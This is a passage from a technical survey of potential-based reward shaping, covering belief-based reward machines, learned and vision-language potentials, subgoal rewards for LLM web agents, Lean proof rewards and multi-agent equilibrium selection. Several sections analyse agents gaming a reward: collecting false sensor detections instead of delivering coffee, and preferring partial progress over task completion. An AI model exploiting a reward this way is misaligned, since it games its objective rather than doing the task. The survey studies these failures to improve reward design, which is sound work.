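In their worked example, 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. The robot moves left and the sensor fires. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cell really has coffee is

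(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

The probability that the detection was correct is only 0.6513 because so few cells have coffee that false alarms are fairly common among detections. Before the move, the robot was almost certainly in the stage "no coffee" (probability 0.9998). It stays there only if the detection was false, so the probability of that stage falls to 0.9998 × (1 − 0.6513) = 0.3486.

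| Event | No coffee | Has coffee | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no detection | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Coffee sensor fires | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 |
| Fires again in the same cell | 0.1215 | 0.8783 | 0.0002 |
| Fires a third time there | 0.0424 | 0.9573 | 0.0003 |

The last two rows show a weakness that Parac and colleagues point out. The robot has bumped into a wall and stayed in place, but the update treats each detection as a separate chance that the robot has picked up coffee. If all three detections have the same cause, the robot should be no more confident than after the first.

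The potential of a belief is the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the machine has no direct arrow, so that "no coffee" has a potential of 2 and "has coffee" has a potential of 3. The first detection raises the robot's potential from 2 to about 2.65, and the two repeats raise it to 2.88 and 2.96. The guarantee still holds despite these unearned gains, because the belief is part of the agent's input, so the potential still depends only on the state, and the gains cancel by the end of the run if the final potential is zero.

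The base reward is a bigger concern because Prob-IRM also computes it from beliefs, as the rise in the probability of "done" minus the rise in the probability of "failed". Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for that reward, and those policies may collect false detections instead of delivering coffee. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy, false detections could gradually build the belief that the task was done, and the program ended the episode too early. The handmade machine, with its direct arrow to "done", did worse than the machines Prob-IRM learned.

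To learn a machine, Prob-IRM turns each noisy record of events into ten plausible exact records. A logic-learning program then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. If the agent's beliefs at the end of its episodes don't match the actual outcomes well enough, the program learns a new machine and the agent starts learning its policy from scratch. The potential therefore stays fixed while the agent learns each policy. People still have to choose the events, provide sensors with known error rates and supply a reliable signal of success or failure.

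Parac and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in the office grid and three in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. It generally did almost as well as an agent given a handmade machine, though it needed time to learn its own. When the sensors were 80% reliable, it did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five, because error-free records of long tasks are rare. Removing the shaping reward in the coffee task slowed learning, but final performance was similar.

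### Potentials from the agent's own values

A potential can also come from the values the agent is already learning. In *Online Learning of Shaping Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010), the agent learns two sets of values at once, one coarse and one fine. On a 100 × 100 grid, for example, the coarse set could have one value for each block of 10 × 10 cells, or 100 values instead of 10,000. Information about a reward spreads across a few blocks much sooner than across a hundred cells, so the coarse values can serve as the potential while the agent learns the fine ones.

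The designer only has to choose the blocks, but a poor choice can mislead the agent. If a wall runs through a block, both sides get the same value even though only one may lead to the goal. Grześ and Kudenko also developed a version for R-max, which relies on the free space assumption.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) does without the coarse grid. Its potential is the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a constant:

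Φ(s) = ηV(s)

In the corridor, suppose γ = 0.9, the step size is 0.5 and η = 0.5. After the robot first docks, the entry for going right in cell 9 is 0.5, so that cell has a potential of 0.25. The next time the robot steps from cell 8 to cell 9, the shaping reward adds 0.9 × 0.25 to the estimate, so the entry in cell 8 rises to 0.34 instead of 0.23.

Shaping increases the weight of the information from cell 9 by half. It adds no new information, and the potential is zero everywhere before the robot first docks. Shaping also amplifies a mistaken value by the same factor, which may help explain why the method sped up learning in some environments and slowed it in others.

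In a tabular problem, the learned values and the potential have to settle together. Shaping lowers the optimal values V* by Φ, so the values the agent learns satisfy V = V* − ηV, or

V = V* / (1 + η)

With η = 0.5, the potential converges to one third of V*, and the best actions are unchanged. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence when values are stored in a table, under conditions on η. There is no such proof for neural networks, where η is another setting to tune.

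### Comparing images with a vision-language model

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and can estimate from a picture how far a task has progressed. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, uses this ability to build a potential for a simulated robot arm from one sentence, such as "Open a drawer".

1. The agent explores without guidance, and the program saves camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of images. The vision-language model answers which image in each pair is closer to the goal, or that there is no difference.
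3. A smaller network learns to give each image a score r that fits these answers. It takes the probability that image A beats image B to be e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).
4. The potential is 0.9 × σ(r), where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. In terminal states it is zero.
5. The program recalculates the shaping rewards of stored moves, and the agent continues training.

If two images have scores of 1 and 0, the network predicts that the first wins 73% of comparisons between them, and their potentials are 0.66 and 0.45. With γ = 0.99, moving from the second state to the first earns a shaping reward of about 0.2. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, as Müller and Kudenko recommended in 2025.

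The experiments used four tasks from Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks, and three from Franka Kitchen, where other objects clutter the view. The base reward was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. The experiments compared VLM-PBRS with the base reward alone, with a detailed handmade reward that used exact positions, and with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward. Each method had five training runs per task. The language models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, and their answers were often wrong.

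| Task | Correct comparisons | VLM-PBRS against the base reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

The model's answers for the door and the drawer were no better overall than always choosing the same image, which would be right 49.5% of the time. In the four Meta-World tasks, the model was strongly biased toward the second image, whichever that was. Agents with VLM-PBRS nevertheless learned the button task faster than those with the handmade reward. RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks.

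### When the model misjudges a state

Suppose the model wrongly assigns a closed drawer a potential of 0.6 and a half-open one 0.3. Pulling the drawer halfway open then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.6, or about −0.3, and pushing it shut gives about +0.3. The agent is likely to leave the drawer alone until it opens it by chance and discovers the base reward. But it can't increase its return by opening and closing the drawer or by keeping it shut. If the program used the score itself as the reward, as RL-VLM-F does, the agent would receive a reward at every step the drawer stayed closed.

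To measure the effect of such mistakes, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that had access to the true progress and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. They ran this test 20 times per setting on the door task. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, with a clear benefit at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, they tended to do worse early in training than agents trained without shaping, but they still learned to open the door, even when every answer was wrong.

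The agents with only wrong answers eventually did better on average than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping rewards made exploration more efficient even though they were misleading. Another possible cause is the size of the replay buffer, which held a million moves for the unshaped agents and 200,000 for the shaped ones, so the two groups learned from different mixtures of old and new experience. Either way, some of the shaped agents' advantage over the unshaped ones probably doesn't come from the model's knowledge of the task.

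VLM-PBRS keeps the main conditions for policy invariance. Under the dynamic-potential theorem, its potential can change during training if the program handles the timing correctly, but Müller and Kudenko warn that frequent reward changes may still hinder convergence.

### Subgoal rewards for web agents

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained a language model to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding and opening an item on a to-do list. The base reward is 1 if a judging model decides the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. Their method, MiRA, adds rewards for progress through subgoals.

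A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into subgoals and checks when the agent has completed them. MiRA then turns these events into a smooth progress score. Suppose a successful run of nine steps has three subgoals, and the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4. Progress rises evenly to one third at step 2, to two thirds at step 4 and to 1 at step 9, so step 7 has a score of 0.87. A network P learns to predict these scores from the current page and the agent's earlier actions, using successful runs only. The agent's reward is

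r + 0.3 × [P(s′) − P(s)]

Wang and colleagues say this follows a "pragmatic shaping perspective" instead of the classical potential-based setting, because the true potential is unknown and practical methods have to learn one. A learned potential needn't break the guarantee, as VLM-PBRS shows. The formula does depart from strict shaping by leaving out γ, which matters whenever the learner discounts, and by not resetting progress to zero when a run ends.

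The second omission lets a failed run keep its reward for partial progress. Suppose one strategy succeeds in 40% of runs and otherwise makes no progress. Another succeeds in only 30% but reaches a progress score of 0.75 when it fails. Ignoring discounting and starting from zero progress, their average returns are

- first strategy: 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52
- second strategy: 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.55

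The agent would prefer the second strategy, which completes fewer tasks. Setting the final progress to zero would remove this preference.

MiRA's policy update uses shaped rewards, but its critic, which estimates the value of each state, learns only from final outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that shaping therefore doesn't bias the agent away from real success. But keeping the shaped rewards out of the critic removes a safeguard, because the critic never learns the shaped values V − Φ and the potentials don't cancel as they eventually do in PPO. An action that raises predicted progress by 0.1 therefore continues to receive an extra 0.03 in the one-step part of the update, even if it doesn't make success more likely.

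The subgoals are a useful but imperfect guide to success. When a successful run and a failed run were picked at random, the successful one had completed a larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time (counting ties as half). But only 60% of successful runs completed every subgoal, so many succeeded without steps that the larger model had treated as necessary.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on shopping sites, a forum, a map and other websites. They started from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had already learned to imitate example runs.

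| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.9% |
| DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 33.3% |
| WebRL, another earlier method | 35.1% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

Without the progress reward, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so the reward accounts for most of its gain over imitation. The agent got stuck repeating itself in about 21% of runs, compared with 33% after imitation only. However, more runs ended with a wrong answer, about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judging model, which often checked whether the agent had reached the right page without checking the details of its answer. This error is in the base reward, so even strict potential-based shaping would have preserved it.

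### Step rewards for formal proofs

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof consists of *tactics*, commands that each transform what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses the result of Lean's check on each tactic as a training signal, so no person or language model has to judge the steps.

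The language model writes four complete proofs of the same theorem. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The program then subtracts the share of the four proofs that succeeded from each score. The result affects only the first token of each tactic, which usually names the command. A separate signal for whether the whole proof succeeded affects every token.

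| Proofs that succeed | Tactic in a valid proof | Before the first error | From the first error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| 0 of 4 | – | −0.05 | −0.10 |

When one of the four proofs succeeds, a sound step in a failed proof receives almost as large a penalty as an error, so the step scores mostly reflect whether the whole proof succeeded. The step scores matter more when all four proofs fail. The whole-proof signal is then the same for all four and provides nothing to learn from, but the step scores still distinguish the sound beginning of each proof from the rest.

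An appendix interprets these scores as a rough version of shaping with the ideal potential described earlier, the chance of completing the current partial proof. Suppose three tactics remain and each has an 80% chance of being error-free. The potential starts at 0.8³ = 0.51, rises to 0.64, 0.8 and 1 as the tactics pass, and falls to 0 at the first error. With γ = 1, the first tactic would earn +0.13 if it passed and −0.51 if it failed.

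The actual scores aren't differences in this potential or any other. A sound step in a failed proof gets a negative score where the ideal potential would give a positive one, and the scores for a proof don't add up to a fixed amount. Later scores also don't affect earlier tactics, whereas they would through a return. The paper explicitly disclaims any formal guarantee of optimality.

It tested the method on two theorem-proving models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and two problem sets, MiniF2F and ProofNet. The figures below are the percentages of theorems proved in at least one of 64 attempts.

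| Training signal | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Steps only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

Using both signals did at least as well as using the whole-proof signal alone in all four columns, but the gains were small. The largest, 1.3 percentage points on MiniF2F, is about three of its 244 problems. A version that summed later step scores into a return reached only 57.5% on MiniF2F with STP-Lean.

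Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, then called a tactic for integer arithmetic that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Lean accepted the substitutions, so only the last call counted as an error, although the whole approach was unproductive. The ideal potential measures the chance of finishing the proof, so it would have been low throughout. Lean's checks of single steps don't measure that chance.

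## Shaping several learners: equilibria stay, outcomes can change

Potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged. But when there are several equilibria, shaping can change which one independent learners reach. A poor potential only slows down a single agent that explores enough, but it may leave a group with a permanently worse outcome.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

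Take any agent i and hold the policies of all the others fixed. The others are then part of the environment. They still influence the next state and agent i's reward, but with probabilities that no longer change, so agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The telescoping sum applies to it as before. If agent i has the potential function Φᵢ, and the usual conditions on endless runs and terminal states hold, then

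Gᵢ′ = Gᵢ − Φᵢ(s₀)

on every possible run. The average over runs falls by the same amount whichever policy agent i follows. Its *best responses*, the policies that earn it the most against those particular opponents, are therefore the same with and without shaping.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response, so shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. The argument applies to each agent separately, so it holds however many agents receive shaping rewards and whether or not they share a potential function.

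In the game with the heavy crate and the small boxes, suppose the starting state has a potential of 1 for robot A and 2 for robot B, and the end of the round has a potential of 0. All of A's rewards then fall by 1 and all of B's by 2:

| | B chooses the crate | B chooses the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses the crate** | 3, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A chooses the boxes** | 2, −2 | 2, 1 |

The equilibria are still both robots at the crate and both at the boxes. The crate is still better for A only if B goes there more than three-quarters of the time. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that shaping preserves any property that depends only on the differences between expected returns or on their order. This includes which joint policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other joint policy is better for one agent without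 being worse for another. However, shaping can change comparisons between the agents' totals. A and B earned the same at the crate before shaping and now earn 3 and 2, so anyone measuring fairness should use the base rewards.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved the result by adding up the shaping rewards along a run. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it independently using Q-values. Their Q-value for player i depends on the actions of all the players, so each state has a table of values like the one above. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from all of player i's entries for state s shifts them equally, so the table's equilibria stay the same. The shifted entries satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped game. Lu and colleagues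 explicitly give each player its own potential function and require a potential of zero in terminal states.

They also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping reward can change the equilibria of some game. Their proof uses a game that is effectively a single-agent task, because only player 1's actions have any effect. Player 1 can go from s₁ to s₃ directly or through s₂. As in the single-agent argument, the base reward favours one route by half as much as the shaping reward favours the other.

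### Rewards for another agent's success

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses that each agent's potential must depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. Designers sometimes encourage cooperation by rewarding one agent when another does well, and this changes the game. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If each player instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The designer may want this, but Garrido-Merchán argues that the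 designer should then report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

*ARMS* (2026) applies the best-response argument to a larger family of reward changes. In a deterministic environment, replacing an agent's reward with any other that ranks all trajectories in the same order leaves the equilibria unchanged. Preserving the order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, for example because another agent randomises. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 9 or 0. The certain 5 is better, since the gamble averages 4.5. Raising the 9 to 20 keeps the three outcomes in order but makes the gamble better. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from all three outcomes, so it also preserves which option has the higher average.

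### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Neither equilibrium proof guarantees that the agents will reach an equilibrium. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities, but from each agent's perspective these change while the others learn. Garrido-Merchán discusses impossibility results that rule out any convergence guarantee covering all games, so Devlin and Kudenko's claim that independent learners will settle on an equilibrium given enough time is too strong in general. Simple learners do settle in the crate game, and we can follow how shaping changes where they end up.

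Suppose both robots use Q-learning with a step size of 0.5, start with all Q-values at zero, choose greedily and break ties at random. If both try the boxes first, each raises its Q-value for the boxes to 1.5 and keeps choosing them. If only one tries the crate, that robot earns nothing and soon ends up at the boxes too. The robots settle on the crate only if both try it first, which happens one time in four.

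Now give the starting state a potential of 5 for both robots, so that every reward falls by 5. The result depends on their first choices:

- If both try the boxes, each receives 3 − 5 = −2 and lowers that entry to −1. The crate's entry is still 0, so both try the crate next, receive 4 − 5 = −1 and lower its entry to −0.5. Further visits bring this entry closer to −1 but never below it, so they stay at the crate.
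- If both try the crate, they switch to the boxes once and then return to the crate for good.
- If they make different choices, each visits the crate alone once, which lowers its entry to −2.5, and both settle on the boxes.

The chance of reaching the better equilibrium has doubled to one in two, even though the potential contains no information about crates or boxes and none of the differences between payoffs has changed.

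This happens because shaping is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. A potential of 5 has the same effect as starting both tables at 5, which is more than any choice earns, so each robot lowers its estimate of its first choice and tries the other. Devlin and Kudenko extended Wiewiora's proof of this equivalence to several learners by including every agent's action and reward in the record of experience. A shaped agent therefore affects the others in the same way as an agent with the matching initial values, and the whole group learns in the same way.

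Devlin and Kudenko connect this with earlier work by Wellman and Hu, who found that the joint policy a group of learners settles on is highly sensitive to their initial beliefs. A single learner eventually corrects a bad initial belief through experience. In a group, the other learners may adapt to the behaviour that the belief caused before the agent corrects it, and that behaviour may then be the agent's best response.

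### Why the learning algorithm matters

Potential-based shaping can influence which equilibrium is reached only through the learner's imperfect estimates and its exploration. A *policy-gradient* learner adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected return. If it could compute this direction exactly, shaping would make no difference, because shaping only subtracts a constant from the expected return, which doesn't change its slope.

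In the crate game, suppose A chooses the crate with probability p and B with probability q. A's expected return is 4pq + 3(1 − p), so its slope in p is 4q − 3, and B's slope in q is 4p − 3. If both robots follow these slopes in small, equal steps, they learn to choose the crate only if p + q starts above 1.5. This region covers one-eighth of all combinations of p and q, and it is the same with any potential function or none.

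Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, also measured the share of starting points from which agents learn to cooperate. They used Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can do something safer alone. On a 21 × 21 grid of starting points, plain policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0%. A method in which each agent accounts for how its current policy will affect the others' later learning raised this to 42.6%. Unlike potential-based shaping, that correction changes the points where learning settles, so they fade it out once it has steered learning towards cooperation.

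"Potential" has a different meaning in game theory, and Garrido-Merchán warns against confusing the two. In a *potential game*, the potential is a function of the agents' joint action, and when one agent alone switches actions, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. In the crate game, this function is 3 if both robots choose the boxes, 1 if both choose the crate and 0 otherwise. Some noisy learning rules favour the equilibrium where the function is highest, which here is the boxes, although both robots would get a higher payoff from the crate. Potential-based shaping can't change the differences between this function's values, because they depend only on differences between payoffs.

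### Boutilier's coordination game

To test their theory, Devlin and Kudenko used a version of a game that Boutilier introduced in 1999. The game has six states and two agents, each with two actions, a and b. Agent 1 first decides whether to take a risk or play safe. If it takes the risk, the two agents must choose the same action without knowing each other's choice.

| State | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
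| s₁ | Agent 1 picks a | Go to s₂ (risky) |
| s₁ | Agent 1 picks b | Go to s₃ (safe) |
| s₂ | Both agents pick the same action | Go to s₄, reward +10 |
| s₂ | The agents pick different actions | Go to s₅, reward −10 |
| s₃ | Any | Go to s₆, reward +9 |
| s₄, s₅, s₆ | Any | Return to s₁ |

Devlin and Kudenko list three equilibria. The agents can go to s₂ and both pick a, go to s₂ and both pick b, or play safe. A joint policy that leads to −10 isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 could get 9 by going to s₃ instead.

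Playing safe is an equilibrium only if agent 2 is unpredictable in s₂. If agent 2 always picked a there, agent 1 would do better by going to s₂ and also picking a, which earns 10 instead of 9. If agent 2 picks a with probability q, the most agent 1 can expect in s₂ is 10 × |2q − 1|, which is at most 9 when q is between 5% and 95%. An ε-greedy agent 2 with ε of at least 0.1 stays in that range because it picks each action at least 5% of the time. Exploration by agent 2 can therefore keep agent 1 at the safe choice even when both have learned to prefer the same action in s₂.

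### The 2011 runs

Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learning agents with γ = 1 for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. The "good" potential gave s₁, s₂ and s₄ the values 5, 10 and 15, to encourage coordination. The "bad" potential gave those values to s₁, s₂ and s₅, to encourage miscoordination. All other states had a potential of 0. These potentials produced the following shaping rewards.

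| Move | Good potential | Bad potential |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | +5 | +5 |
| s₁ to s₃ | −5 | −5 |
| s₂ to s₄ (same action) | +5 | −10 |
| s₂ to s₅ (different actions) | −10 | +5 |
| s₃ to s₆ | 0 | 0 |
| s₄ back to s₁ | −10 | +5 |
| s₅ back to s₁ | +5 | −10 |
| s₆ back to s₁ | +5 | +5 |

In both columns, the rewards for every complete loop from s₁ back to s₁ add up to zero. In a fourth condition, the agents received bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering s₁, s₂ and s₅, with no deduction for leaving.

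| Extra reward | Runs that reached coordination | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | Never settled on miscoordination |
| Good potential | 100% | – |
| Bad potential | 0% | Played safe |
| Entry bonuses | – | Settled on miscoordination |

With the good potential, agents were more likely to coordinate after 2,000 episodes than unshaped agents ever were. The bad potential also sped up learning, with agents settling after about 10,000 episodes instead of 29,000, but they settled on the worse equilibrium. An earlier plateau usually means that shaping has helped a single agent, but with several agents the designer also needs to check how well they perform once learning levels off.

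The agents' first visits to s₂ may explain why the bad potential led to safe play. If the game gives its rewards on arrival, matching earns +10 and mismatching −10 without shaping. The good potential changes these to +15 and −20, and the bad one to 0 and −5. With the bad potential, agent 1 therefore gets no immediate reward even when the agents coordinate, while the safe route gives 9. The agents recover the deduction for coordinating when they return to s₁, but they have to learn this first.

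The entry bonuses changed the game. A loop through s₅ now gives 10 + 30 + 5 − 10 = 35, a loop through s₄ gives 10 + 5 + 10 = 25, and a safe loop gives 5 + 9 = 14. Miscoordination is therefore an equilibrium, since either agent would lose 10 by switching to match the other. The original equilibria have all disappeared, because agents that match can gain 10 if one of them switches, and agent 1 can always expect more from s₂ than from playing safe.

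The bad potential and the entry bonuses are hard to compare directly because s₅ had a potential of only 15 but an entry bonus of 30. An entry bonus makes mismatching better than matching only if it exceeds 20, the difference between −10 and +10. With an entry bonus of 15, a loop through s₅ would have given 20, still less than the 25 for coordination. The 2011 experiment therefore shows that a large direct bonus can create a bad equilibrium, but doesn't test a potential of the same size.

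### Random potentials and a lower safe reward

The random potentials in Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 experiment were large enough for such a test. Each agent assigned its own new random potential to every state it entered. In one condition, all potentials were between 0 and 50. In the other, the potential of s₅ was between 35 and 50 and those of all other states were between 0 and 15, which strongly favoured miscoordination. The experiment ran for 500 episodes with γ = 0.99, again with 100 repetitions.

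No group settled on miscoordination, although potentials of 35 to 50 on s₅ are far above the threshold of 20 for an entry bonus. An agent that gained 40 points on entering s₅ lost the same 40 on the next move, so a complete loop still earned it the −10. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time, and both kinds of random shaping raised that rate. Random potentials contain no useful advice about which action to choose in s₂, so the improvement probably came from the disturbance, which kept the agents from settling on the safe choice too early.

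The result of under 10% isn't comparable with the 72% from 2011, because the safe reward in the 2012 game was 5 instead of 9. The lower safe reward should have made the risk more attractive, since agent 1 now prefers to play safe only if agent 2 picks action a between 25% and 75% of the time. The shorter training is a likely reason for the worse result. The exploration rate ε started at 0.3 and shrank by 1% after each episode. Once agent 1 preferred the safe route, it entered s₂ only through random moves, with a probability of 0.15 at first and less in each later episode. That adds up to about 15 visits in the whole run, which leaves little opportunity to learn to coordinate and then to learn that coordination brings a higher reward.

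Devlin also retested the 2011 potentials with these later settings. Surprisingly, the potential designed to encourage miscoordination now did better on average than the one designed to encourage coordination, and both did better than no shaping. A third potential, which assigned 5, 10 and 15 to s₁, s₃ and s₆, always led to safe play.

Devlin's explanation is that the "bad" potential drew agents into s₂, where they could discover coordination. He adds that matching there still earned a positive reward and mismatching a negative one, but by the potentials he lists, matching earned 0 and mismatching about −5. Matching was still better. His explanation doesn't account for why the "good" potential did worse, since it drew agents into s₂ just as strongly. The good potential may have punished early mistakes too heavily. A first mismatch earned −20 with it but only about −5 with the bad one, so agent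 1 may have given up on s₂ sooner. When exploration is brief, keeping the penalty for early failures mild may matter more than clearly rewarding success.

The same potential function produced no coordination in one version of the game, but in another it produced more coordination than the supposedly better function. A designer can't judge a potential for several learners only by which outcome it gives the highest value. The safe reward, the exploration schedule and how far the first rewards fall short of expectations all affect which equilibrium the agents reach. The only practical check is to train the group many times and count the outcomes.

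### A game that ends one move earlier

The equilibrium guarantee fails if an episode can end in a state with non-zero potential, for the same reason as with a single agent. Grześ showed this with the coordination game. In his version, an episode ends after two moves, in s₄, s₅ or s₆. The bad state s₅ has potential M, and every other state has potential 0.

With γ = 1, a safe reward of 9 and rewards given on arrival, the shaping reward for moving from s₂ to s₅ is M, and the agents never make the move that would cancel it. The totals for an episode are as follows.

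| Outcome | No shaping | M = 15 | M = 30 | M = 30, set to 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate (s₄) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Miscoordinate (s₅) | −10 | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Play safe (s₆) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the agents plan to pick different actions in s₂. Either of them could switch and earn 10 by matching the other, or agent 1 could play safe and earn 9. Neither change is worthwhile if

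M − 10 > 10, or M > 20

so any potential above 20 makes miscoordination an equilibrium. It also destroys the two coordinated equilibria, because an agent whose partner expects to match can now gain by picking the other action. With discounting, the threshold rises only slightly, to 20/γ, or about 20.2 for γ = 0.99. Setting the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends restores the original game.

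This problem didn't arise in either the 2011 or the 2012 experiment. Devlin and Kudenko report 300,000 action choices in 100,000 episodes, or three per episode. The first two take the agents to s₄, s₅ or s₆, and the third takes them back to s₁. Every episode therefore ended in s₁ after three moves, so the leftover term γ³Φ(s₁) was the same whatever the agents did. It couldn't favour any outcome, even though s₁ had a potential of 5.

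The 2012 paper reports 15,000 action choices over 500 episodes, or 30 per episode. Devlin's thesis reports 1,500 for the same experiment, so 15,000 is evidently a misprint and these episodes also had three moves. Their final potential was random, but it was always the potential of s₁ and didn't depend on the agents' route.

The 2012 result depended on the third move. Without it, the potentials that favoured s₅ would have given miscoordinating agents an average of about 42.5 − 10 = 32.5 per episode and coordinating agents about 7.5 + 10 = 17.5, before subtracting the starting potential. The same random potentials that did not change the equilibria in the three-move game would have made miscoordination the best outcome in a two-move game.

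Devlin and Kudenko didn't mention the condition on final states in their 2011 proof, which covers endless runs. Lu and colleagues included it in their definition without explaining it. Devlin derived it in his 2013 thesis, four years before Grześ published his example. He suggested adding one last move to a state where nothing more happens and the potential is zero. He also noted that with discounting, episodes are often long enough for the leftover term to become negligible. But this game is too short for that, and at γ = 0.99 the agents keep 98% of the final potential after two moves.

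## Multiagent case studies

Designers have used shaping to help simulated footballers, robots and aircraft learn to cooperate. Groups trained with shaping usually learned faster than those trained without it, and some also reached better joint policies. This is consistent with the equilibrium guarantee, which does not specify which equilibrium the agents will reach. It is harder to establish that an extra reward for one agent also helped the group. Several studies measured only the agents' rewards, changed the base reward as well, or compared their method with a weak potential.

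### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a potential to encourage a Q-learning agent to cooperate. Two players played 40,000 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned them 3 points each and mutual defection 1. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the other 0. An agent's state was the pair of actions from the previous round.

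The potential had to come from a cooperative strategy that is stable when both players use it. Babes and colleagues checked all 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round and found three that are best responses to themselves after every possible round. These were always defecting, "grim" (defecting unless both players cooperated last time) and Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. Pavlov earns by far the most of the three, so they set each state's potential to the return when both players follow Pavlov from there. With γ = 0.9 and no exploratory moves, this gives

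- after matching actions: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30
- after different actions: 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28

If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating but leads to a state worth 2 points less, or 1.8 after discounting. The shaped agent's first updates therefore favour cooperation by 0.8. Without shaping, an agent whose table starts at zero initially learns only about the extra point, so it favours defection. If the opponent defects, the potentials favour defecting too, by 28 to 25.2, which protects the shaped agent from lasting exploitation.

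Babes and colleagues initialized the Q-table with the potentials, which for this learner has the same effect as shaping. The results table gives payoffs per round over the last 5,000 rounds, from 1,000 runs.

| Strategy | Against a Q-learner: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Against constant cooperation: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |
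| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Q-learning | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |

Shaping mainly improved the bad runs. The lower quartile rose from 1.507 to 2.253, while the median hardly changed and the upper quartile fell slightly. Babes and colleagues call this consistent convergence to cooperation, although 2.253 is well short of 3. The opponent presumably benefited too, since a learner doesn't keep cooperating with a player that exploits it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, taught cooperation more reliably. But it gave up a point per round against an opponent that always cooperates, which the shaped agent learned to exploit.

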